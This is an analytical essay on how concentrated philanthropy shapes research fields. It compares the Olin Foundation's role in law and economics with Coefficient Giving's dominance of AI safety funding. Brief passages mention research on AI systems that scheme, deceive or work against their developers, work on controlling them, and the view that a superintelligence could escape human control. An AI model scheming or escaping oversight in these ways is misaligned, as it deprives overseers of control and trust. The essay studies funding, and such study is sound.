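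Olin's defenders say that law schools already leaned left and that the left had richer backers. The *Journal of Legal Education*'s *Book Review* of Teles describes how the Ford Foundation and the American Bar Association supported an effort to "liberalize the legal profession", with Ford funding legal clinics for the poor. Ford also helped to create public-interest law firms, as the conservative Philanthropy Daily points out. Olin's assets never exceeded $118 million, according to National Review (2005), while Ford had $11 billion in 2004, more than 90 times as much. On this view, the legal profession was never neutral, and Olin strengthened its weaker side.

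The judges' course can be defended in the same way. Ash and colleagues say that it taught only mainstream economics, and judges appointed by both parties praised it. Robert Carter, a judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy" but credited Manne with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Judges who learn to consider what a rule costs may decide cases better, even if they then rule against regulators more often. Ash and colleagues also cite another study, which found that litigants were less likely to appeal against trained judges' antitrust decisions.

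Opponents point first to the funders. In 1980 the *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors to Manne's centre and observed that they almost always had a case before some federal judge. Friedman and Samuelson both taught there, but George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne confined liberal economists to unfamiliar topics and "did not provide for too much balance". After the courses, judges ruled against agencies that protected workers and the environment, and sent more people to prison. Two of the study's researchers, Naidu and Ash, wrote for the LPE Project that training judges was the law and economics movement's "most profitable gambit". Opponents argue that, without anyone bribing a judge or falsifying a lecture, the university centre gave companies access to the courts that they could not have bought openly.

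Academic freedom is only a partial answer to this charge, because it may have made the teaching more persuasive. Ash and colleagues cite a model by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica in which a biased adviser gains influence by committing to report the results of an analysis honestly. A judge might, for example, strike down a rule only if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely to do more harm than good. If she believes that 30 per cent of rules are harmful, she will uphold them all unless she gets more information.

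An economist now offers her a method that, out of 100 rules, flags all 30 harmful ones but also 30 of the 70 good ones. A flagged rule is exactly 50 per cent likely to be harmful, so she strikes down all 60. The economist has told her the truth and she understands his method's errors, yet she strikes down twice as many rules as she would if she could identify the harmful ones. So a donor who wants fewer rules needs only to find an honest economist who uses this method.

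Olin's funding is easier to defend in law schools than in courts. Professors who disliked law and economics could attack it in print and teach their students something else. A worker whose case came before a Manne-trained judge could not choose another judge and may not have known about the course. The evidence of the foundation's influence is also stronger for the courts. *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (Cao, 2020) found that judges from law schools with many law and economics scholars used more economic reasoning. But students choose their law schools, and many of those scholars might have found posts without Olin's money, so this finding can't establish what the foundation changed.

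### Balance in a portfolio and balance in a field

A donor's grants can make a field more varied even if they all support one outlook. Suppose a donor funds 30 projects in each of two fields, all by scholars sceptical of regulation. The first field already has many projects, most of them by supporters of regulation, while the second is small and evenly split.

| Field | Supporters and sceptics before | Supporters and sceptics after | Entropy score before | Entropy score after |
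|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, leans towards regulation | 90 and 10 | 90 and 40 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Small, evenly split | 5 and 5 | 5 and 35 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The donor's own portfolio scores 0 in both cases, but its grants widen the range of outlooks in the large field and narrow it in the small one. This assumes that the 30 projects are additional and that the grants do not draw researchers away from other work, as food-industry funding might draw them away from studying diet.

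Teles's history suggests that American law schools in the 1970s were closer to the large field, though it doesn't count projects. Whether Olin broadened the range of views also depends on where one draws the boundary. Olin probably widened legal scholarship as a whole, even though its early grants went to a narrow school of thought. For judges, the relevant comparison is with whatever else they were learning about regulation, and two weeks with mostly free-market economists may have been the only economics course many of them ever took.

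Funders with strong and opposing views can therefore produce a varied field between them. Requiring each one to balance its own grants might even reduce variety, if cautious boards responded by choosing only moderates. But this division of labour works only if no funder is too large. If a donor supplies a share s of a field's money and gives a fraction p of it to one outlook, while the others give a fraction q of theirs, that outlook receives

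s · p + (1 − s) · q

of the total. When s is 0.1, a donor that cuts p from 100 to 50 per cent changes the field's split by 5 points. When s is 0.7, the same decision changes it by 35 points, so the charge that like-minded donors built AI safety depends partly on how much of the money they supplied.

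## Coefficient Giving: one dominant funder in AI safety

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. The organisation, which was called Open Philanthropy until that November, mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, a foundation the couple started in 2011.

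Good Ventures provides the money, and Coefficient's staff recommend how to spend it. Coefficient writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". It has now opened its programmes to other donors as shared funds, and reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the outside money went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the AI safety programme still relied largely on the couple behind Good Ventures.

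### How staff find grants

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes three ways Coefficient's staff make grants. They respond to proposals, often reshaping them, renew and enlarge grants to organisations that have done well, and create new organisations. The head of the AI governance and policy team calls the third approach "active grantmaking" in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Staff identify a project that would fill a gap, such as technology for verifying an international AI treaty. Then they look for a founder and persuade that person to take the money, adapting the project to the founder's strengths and views.

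Active grantmaking takes far more staff time than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to make room for it. It explained that nobody had sent good proposals for most of the work its staff wanted done. Active grantmaking can fill such gaps, but the same small staff decides what counts as a gap. It also ties a new organisation unusually closely to its funder, which came up with the idea for the organisation, found its leader and pays its bills.

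Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas and required only 300 words from applicants at first. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Four of the eight favourite topics came from adversarial machine learning, in which one team builds safeguards and another tries to break them. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Open Philanthropy wanted work that went beyond sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied method at the time. But it set a high bar for proposals in three areas, including entirely new ways of making superintelligent systems safe, even though it thought that every current approach might prove insufficient. A high bar may be sensible if most radical proposals are weak, but it also makes funding hardest to get for the researchers who would add most to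 topic diversity.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, extends the search for founders. According to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the organisation is using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Coefficient has published a list of initiatives it wants, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* invites founders to pitch better ones. Software filters out proposals that look AI-generated or don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission, so some founders may not find out whether a person read theirs.

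Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in all of 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is slightly more than all the other funders in the table below gave in 2025 combined. Staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

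Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

### How concentrated the money is

The grant platform Manifund regularly updates the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. The version of 1 November 2026 has these figures, in millions of dollars:

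| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
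| Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

For 2025, the index is

(409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) / 566.2² ≈ 0.54.

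Two equal funders would give 0.50 and three would give 0.33. On these figures, the concentration of AI safety philanthropy fell in one year from slightly above the level of two equal funders to about the level of three.

Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is an estimate. The foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. If it gave nothing, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 per cent and the index would be 0.42.

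The figures for Coefficient are also uncertain. The $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. With Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, its share is 69 per cent and the index is 0.50. The *Bulletin* describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for all catastrophic risks. If $150 million of it went to biosecurity, Coefficient's share would be about 50 per cent. But Coefficient counts biosecurity separately and expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone, so this correction may be unnecessary.

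Some money appears twice in the list, because Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the four smaller funders. Two funders have no figure for 2025. Multi-year grants, such as Epoch's, seem to be counted in full when Coefficient commits the money, so the total for a year of large commitments can overstate that year's spending. The list also leaves out most government money and the safety researchers at AI companies, so it measures concentration in philanthropy rather than in AI safety as a whole.

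Moskovitz also gives through other funds. In 2026 he joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Lightcone Commons expected about $5 million from him and $10 million from Tallinn for its first round. If Coefficient's $1 billion all comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, which is roughly what its staff expected from Good Ventures, regrouping the 2026 figures by donor raises the couple's share from 54 to 56 per cent and the index from 0.33 to 0.35. The true index would be a little lower, because this calculation treats pooled funds such as Astralis as single donors.

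The change is small for the field as a whole but matters a lot to anyone looking for money that doesn't come from Moskovitz. He supplied 46 per cent of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which seems an obvious alternative. Different evaluators assessed the applications to that round, so an applicant whom Coefficient had rejected did get a new assessment. A rejected applicant is less certain to get one from the dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises on AI safety.

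### What dependence means for a grantee

Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year and gets $7 million of it from Coefficient. If Coefficient doesn't renew the grant, few other funders could replace the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended 115 grants averaging about $550,000, and the organisation would need about 13 grants of that size to make up the $7 million. The four largest alternatives in the table, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, don't take general applications.

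Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, thinks the best test of concentration is whether another funder could become an organisation's main supporter if the current one left. He believes many of Coefficient's grantees would fail it. He also recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. An organisation can drop a plan at that point without anyone at Coefficient hearing of it. Lewars doesn't say how common such meetings are, or whether any concerned AI safety. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

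A grantee can also lack money for reasons unrelated to its views. In replies to questions about *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its author explained why this can happen even to organisations that Coefficient rates highly. Staff may have no time to investigate a renewal, or may have made a grant too recently to reconsider the organisation. They may also think the extra work is good but that the money would do more good elsewhere. In some cases, though, they know something unfavourable about an organisation that other funders don't. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, so another donor may take a shortage of money as a bad sign and also decline to give.

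Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). If a grantee limits Coefficient to half of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Coefficient. If every grantee had set this limit in 2025, Coefficient could have given only as much as all other funders combined, or about $157 million instead of $409 million. Under the same limit, it could give about $850 million based on the 2026 figures, which is much closer to what it plans to give.

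FAR.AI has tried to spread its funding. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and says this variety helps keep its research independent. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share, so an outsider can't tell whether FAR.AI could manage without Coefficient.

### When the donors changed their minds

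One donor's preferences can affect which work gets funded. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. It told grantees that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. The donors, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision because they felt stretched too thin and wanted to support fewer strategies with more conviction.

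Good Ventures published no list of these areas. People who worked in them named wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could matter morally). Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds, and that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk". According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, Good Ventures would no longer allow Open Philanthropy's staff to fund work on wild animals.

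Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, replaced only part of the funding it lost. It reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that another foundation would support its research on insects through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It also suspected that it had lost significant money for research on digital minds. It had raised some money for that research elsewhere, but without any long-term commitment from funders.

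Moskovitz gave his reasons in a public discussion below Berger's post. He said grants took his attention and energy as well as his money, because people hold him responsible for whatever follows from them. San Franciscans associated him with a controversial district attorney because Good Ventures had once funded unrelated work by a group that later supported the attorney. Moskovitz said he would rather give up some valuable projects than keep answering for work he didn't fully believe in.

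The withdrawal also affected AI safety. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, said his organization, which runs the online forum LessWrong, could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy. He complained that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions rather than narrowed its priorities. Moskovitz replied that he had needed to make broad decisions. He agreed that they had produced a "chilling effect", said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it.

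The cuts amounted to less than 5 per cent of the money, but every other grantee had now seen the donors drop subjects that the donors' own advisers valued. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider funding work on digital minds again, along with more work on AI policy by right-of-centre groups. A researcher who had changed fields in the meantime would gain little from the reversal.

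The episode is stronger evidence of a funder's influence than a match between its opinions and its grantees', because Good Ventures itself said that the quality of the work was not the reason. How much research was lost is less clear, since some projects found other money and others might have ended anyway.

### Whether critics lose their grants

Habryka's case is also the closest thing to a test of whether Coefficient's critics lose their funding. In the 2024 discussion he said that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world, and that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building grant programmes that would have brought in other donors. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. Another participant doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have helped, because Tallinn was an independent donor and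 was already willing to pay for the programmes.

Lightcone lost its grants, but Moskovitz's stated reasons were the community around it and the trouble of answering for that community, not Habryka's criticism. Habryka repeated his complaints in a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Its hosts called the episode one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent them a written response. The next year, Moskovitz became one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had announced.

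Public criticism therefore didn't rule out Moskovitz's support, although most of that money passes through Lightcone Commons to other people. Lightcone Commons would keep about $150,000 of a $5 million contribution at its standard 3 per cent fee. Moskovitz also made this choice as a donor, so it is weak evidence of how Coefficient's staff would treat a critic who applied to them.

It is unclear whether any current grantee has sharply criticised Coefficient in public and then won a renewal. The lack of a well-known case could mean that grantees are content, that they complain in private, or that they keep quiet to protect their funding. An anonymous survey might help distinguish between these explanations if it included former grantees and people who decided not to apply.

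### The case for a dominant funder

Without Coefficient Giving, the Herfindahl index of funding concentration for 2025 would fall from 0.54 to 0.25, the same as for four equal funders. But the field would have had $157 million instead of $566 million. Much of Coefficient's dominance comes from how little other donors give. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety.

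Coefficient's size also gives it advantages that many small funders would struggle to match. It can pay for a large research organisation from its first day, or promise an established one three years of funding, which gives researchers more freedom than a series of short grants. It has made hundreds of AI grants over a decade and seen what became of them, sometimes through information that grantees share only with funders. It can also hedge within one organisation, with one team planning for transformative AI within a few years while others spread their work across different possible timelines.

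Moskovitz and Tuna answer to no voters or shareholders, so they can pay for work that looks strange. They funded research on catastrophic risks from AI seven years before ChatGPT's release. Redwood's work on controlling AI systems that resist their developers has since spread to the UK AI Security Institute. Good Ventures also supported unpopular work on shrimp and insects before withdrawing from it in 2024.

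Coefficient has called for more funders. In an October 2025 appeal, it said it could typically point other donors to grants that would do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' next grants in AI safety. Some of these opportunities exist because Good Ventures prefers not to fund certain groups, such as some conservative groups that work on AI policy. Others exist because policy groups gain credibility from donors who share their politics or region. Coefficient has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to encourage its grantees to diversify their funding. It also supported Longview, now a large adviser, in its early years.

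The estimate of two to five times is Coefficient's own, and a high figure helps it recruit donors to advise. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Coefficient's dominance leaves valuable work underfunded when one couple would rather not fund it, no matter how much expertise Coefficient has.

Expert funders can also misjudge which research to support. In the same appeal, Coefficient conceded that it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of this research in the meantime. But that fund gave about $15 million in 2025, less than 4 per cent of Coefficient's total, so it could make up for only a small part of the delay.

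Lewars doesn't want Coefficient to shrink. He wants it to have equals, and would prefer two organisations of its present size to one twice as large, because the second could support good work that the first had wrongly rejected. How much this would help depends on whether they made the same mistakes. Suppose that each has enough money and rejects a good proposal with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their decisions. The probability that both reject it is

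p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If each funder rejects 40 per cent of good proposals (p = 0.4), two funders that judge independently will both turn down 16 per cent of them. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), that share rises to 28 per cent. If they always agree, it is 40 per cent, the same as with a single funder.

Lewars concedes that new foundations might hire people with the same outlook, compete with Coefficient for scarce staff and choose grants less well at first. Even with poorer judgement, a second funder could reduce the number of good proposals that go unfunded. If it rejected half of all good proposals independently of Coefficient, both funders would reject only 20 per cent of them. That share would be higher if the second funder were as skilled as Coefficient but its decisions had a correlation of 0.5 with Coefficient's. The less skilled funder would probably also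 support more bad proposals, which matters most when a project could do harm.

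## Has philanthropic money narrowed the ideas in AI safety?

AI safety depends heavily on one donor, though such a field could still contain many competing ideas. Critics doubt that AI safety does, and several blame the philanthropists who fund it. Some say donors have made the field's researchers think alike. Others say donors have drawn money and attention away from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

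### The critics' case

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, describes how a shared outlook spreads in AI safety. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed its careers advice, online forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, finds forums that debate the future of AI, and takes a job at a technology company because of what she has read. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step she meets more people who already share the community's concerns, though nobody tells her what to conclude.

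Donors pay for many of these steps. Ahmed and colleagues point to the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried used in 2022 to support organisations, research and media that spread the community's ideas. Their account makes it plausible that money shaped the field by attracting and selecting people. But they set out to describe one community and did not examine others in the same depth. Fellowships and conferences also helped unite the field of law and economics, so these practices may be normal for a young field with a generous donor.

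In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (WIRED, 30 November 2022), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, describes effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement whose ideology now drives AI research. She says it has created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The movement was already under scrutiny for its ties to Bankman-Fried when the essay appeared. If Gebru is right about the race, the donors did something worse than narrow the field, but testing her claim would require knowing what AI companies would have built without them.

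Some criticism came from inside the movement. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the methods used to study existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction, were not yet fit for purpose. They said these methods might even increase harm, partly because researchers had not worked out how to accommodate people with different values. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. One disagreement was about whether potential funders would turn against them and their institutions. Her account is evidence that fear of losing funding strained working relationships, whether or not any funder would have punished them.

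Cremer wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, pay for critical work and give more people a say over grants. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) lists a reply to her proposals called *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. Donors are entitled to decide how their money is spent, as the title suggests, but they can still choose too narrowly.

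Some critics on the American right see the same network of donors and grantees as a lobby for regulating AI. Good Ventures' past reluctance to fund some conservative policy groups makes their claim easier to believe. But the claim is mainly about advocacy, and a donor could pay for one-sided advocacy while funding a wide range of technical research.

### What safety researchers publish

Whether the field looks broad or narrow depends on what counts as AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used a broad definition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for AI papers that used forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, as when a system misclassifies a corrupted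 image, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction. They concluded that AI safety extends ordinary engineering practice, and that people can work on it without accepting predictions of existential risk.

That is good evidence that a varied literature exists, but not that philanthropists support it. A researcher who makes image classifiers more robust, for example, may never have needed philanthropic money. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where many researchers in the donor-funded part of the field publish.

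Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety more narrowly, following AI companies' safety policies, which focus on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and it identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The entropy scores below are calculated from their counts of papers in 19 safety topics and 20 ethics topics.

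| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share in the three largest topics | 72.5% | 59.7% |
| Topic entropy score | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Papers that use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Papers that include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Papers that mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

By these figures, safety research is more concentrated, although the gap depends partly on how Silva and Oduro defined their categories. The three largest safety topics are interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training methods meant to make models behave as intended.

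If donors who fear catastrophe had dictated what researchers present at conferences, one would expect different topics from these. Work on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks and the control of untrustworthy systems came to only 28 papers in six years. Only two of these were about control, the central focus of Redwood Research. Donor-funded researchers probably publish much of this work elsewhere, so conference papers are a poor guide to what philanthropists have funded.

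The same data are more useful for judging whether safety research has crowded out ethics research. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while safety grew, and ethics kept a share of roughly 5 to 7 per cent of all conference papers, so safety did not expand by shrinking ethics. Ethics might still have grown faster without a well-funded safety field alongside it. At the general machine learning and language conferences, ethics made up 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025, against 6.4 per cent for safety.

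Silva and Oduro are concerned that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. None of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race. Under their definition, most work on social bias counts as ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers in either field that focused on race. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro attribute the rise of AI safety partly to money, but they did not record who funded the papers.

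### Why safety and ethics researchers seldom collaborate

If donors had built a closed community, its members would be expected to write papers mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested for this pattern. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. They then mapped who had written papers together, including only authors with at least two papers in the sample.

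They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because each cross-field collaboration counts once in it but lowers the figures for both fields. Out of 100 collaborations, these percentages imply that about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 were between the two fields. If researchers had ignored field when choosing partners, about 50 of the 100 would have been between the two fields.

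The divide is real but less clear-cut than the headline figure implies. Just over half of the 4,564 researchers on the map had used keywords from both fields, and the three percentages are exactly what you would get by leaving these people out or assigning each to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this reliance on a few authors comes from the shape of the network. Their definition of safety is also broad. Only about 27 per cent of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro could match between the two studies meet the narrower definition.

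Researchers in the two fields also rarely discuss each other's ideas. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how seriously each paper dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model found no substantial engagement with the other field in 95.4 per cent of the papers. Of the other 163, 59 were attempts to connect the two fields' problems and 32 were attacks on the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be attacks, but only 1.5 per cent of them were.

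Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams as one cause of the divide, but did not measure them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the role of funding open and say it may be a main cause of the most hostile exchanges. Kasirzadeh has some experience of mixed funding, with a post at Google DeepMind and money for this work from Schmidt Sciences, which also funds AI safety.

Academic disciplines could produce much of the separation even without donors. Suppose 90 of 100 safety researchers and 30 of 100 ethics researchers are computer scientists. If computer scientists picked co-authors at random from among themselves, and everyone else did the same, about 69 per cent of collaborations would fall within safety or within ethics, compared with 50 per cent if discipline played no part. Careers add to the effect, because students write papers with their supervisors and look for jobs where their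 supervisors have contacts. People who fear a future catastrophe may also seek each other out, whoever pays them.

The cost of research may also explain what safety researchers leave out. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle (2.6 on average), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and difficulty finding participants (1.8). One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A researcher with an ordinary budget therefore has a strong reason to test models instead of people, even if no donor has expressed a preference.

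This explanation works less well for the largest funders. A hundred studies at $300,000 each would cost $30 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. If large donors rarely pay for such studies, they either value them less than other work or receive few good proposals. The second reason is plausible because some interviewees' supervisors discouraged work with human participants. Technical researchers also valued such work less than social scientists did. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite safety and ethics, but one interviewee felt that even there "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee, who helps review grant applications, saw funders becoming more interested in social research.

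### What AI safety gained and lost outside universities

Philanthropy has also let AI safety researchers work outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that they gained speed and freedom this way but lost outside scrutiny. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee has felt able to criticise its funder's social circle in public.

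David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics regarded work on alignment as "very fringe". Universities also lacked the computing power and engineers to train the most advanced models. Academic publishing was slow for researchers who expected dangerous systems within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in most fields.

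The alternative to academia was a small community of non-profits, companies and online forums, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers are often friends or partners. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. The article also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago. The paper warns that a close group of worried scientists may read too much into what they observe.

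These habits make a funder's taste more influential. A young scientist who doubts her funder's favourite method can usually build a reputation among strangers who review her papers, but that is harder if her funder, reviewers and future employers all belong to the same circle. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, for example, calls the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count, but it also takes few resources to start and attracts students, so its popularity doesn't settle whether he is right.

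Donors were only partly responsible for this separation. They supported people whom universities had mostly dismissed, and academic interest has since grown. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. The programme pairs new researchers with mentors and relies on donors close to effective altruism. Many of these newcomers could bring habits and contacts from other fields, unless programmes select those who already think like the people running them.

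### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the donors say the money funded research on a question almost everyone else ignored. Transformer accepts that effective altruists dominate AI safety partly because they started working on it so early, and that American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment. Without donors, some of these researchers would probably have worked on something unrelated to AI risk. If so, the money widened AI research as a whole even if all the grantees thought alike, much as the Olin Foundation's early grants probably widened legal scholarship. This defence is less persuasive now that conferences accept more than a thousand safety papers a year, because how donors divide their money within the field matters more today.

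Defenders can also point to fierce disagreements. Redwood Research works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped found the field, thinks any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and cause human extinction. Oliver Habryka told his former funder that its grants were bad for the world. They disagree about which methods can work and whether companies should be building such systems at all.

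But they all take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. So donors could have narrowed the questions researchers ask while leaving them free to give very different answers. A researcher who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, or that discrimination by present systems matters more, may never apply for a grant. Funders can try to correct for this, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with separate tracks meant to add viewpoints.

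AI ethics has also depended on wealthy sponsors. Gebru co-led a team at Google until 2020, when, according to TIME, she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which has relied on grants from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. If patronage narrows ideas, it may have done so in AI ethics as well as AI safety. Google, as a sponsor, put direct pressure on Gebru over a particular paper, which is more serious than anything in Cremer's account of her own fears.

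### A before-and-after test

A better test would follow researchers when a funder arrives or leaves for reasons unrelated to their work. The FTX Future Fund offers such a case. It began making grants in 2022 and dissolved that November, when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Its grantees lost a source of money even though no one had changed their mind about AI safety.

One could compare them with similar researchers who had other funders. Say that catastrophic risk accounted for 80 per cent of the grantees' work in 2022 and 60 per cent three years later, while the comparison group went from 70 to 65 per cent. The estimated effect of losing the money would be

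(60 − 80) − (65 − 70) = −15 percentage points.

A fall of that size would suggest that funding had kept people on the topic. If grantees instead continued the same work with other funding, their own convictions would be the better explanation. The comparison would have to include people who left AI research and count forum posts and preprints as well as conference papers.

ChatGPT, which came out in the same month that FTX collapsed, changed what many AI researchers wanted to study. The comparison group would correct for this only if ChatGPT affected both groups in the same way. Good Ventures stopped funding research on digital minds in 2024, which allows a second test at a different time. If Good Ventures resumes this funding, a study could check whether researchers who had left the subject come back.

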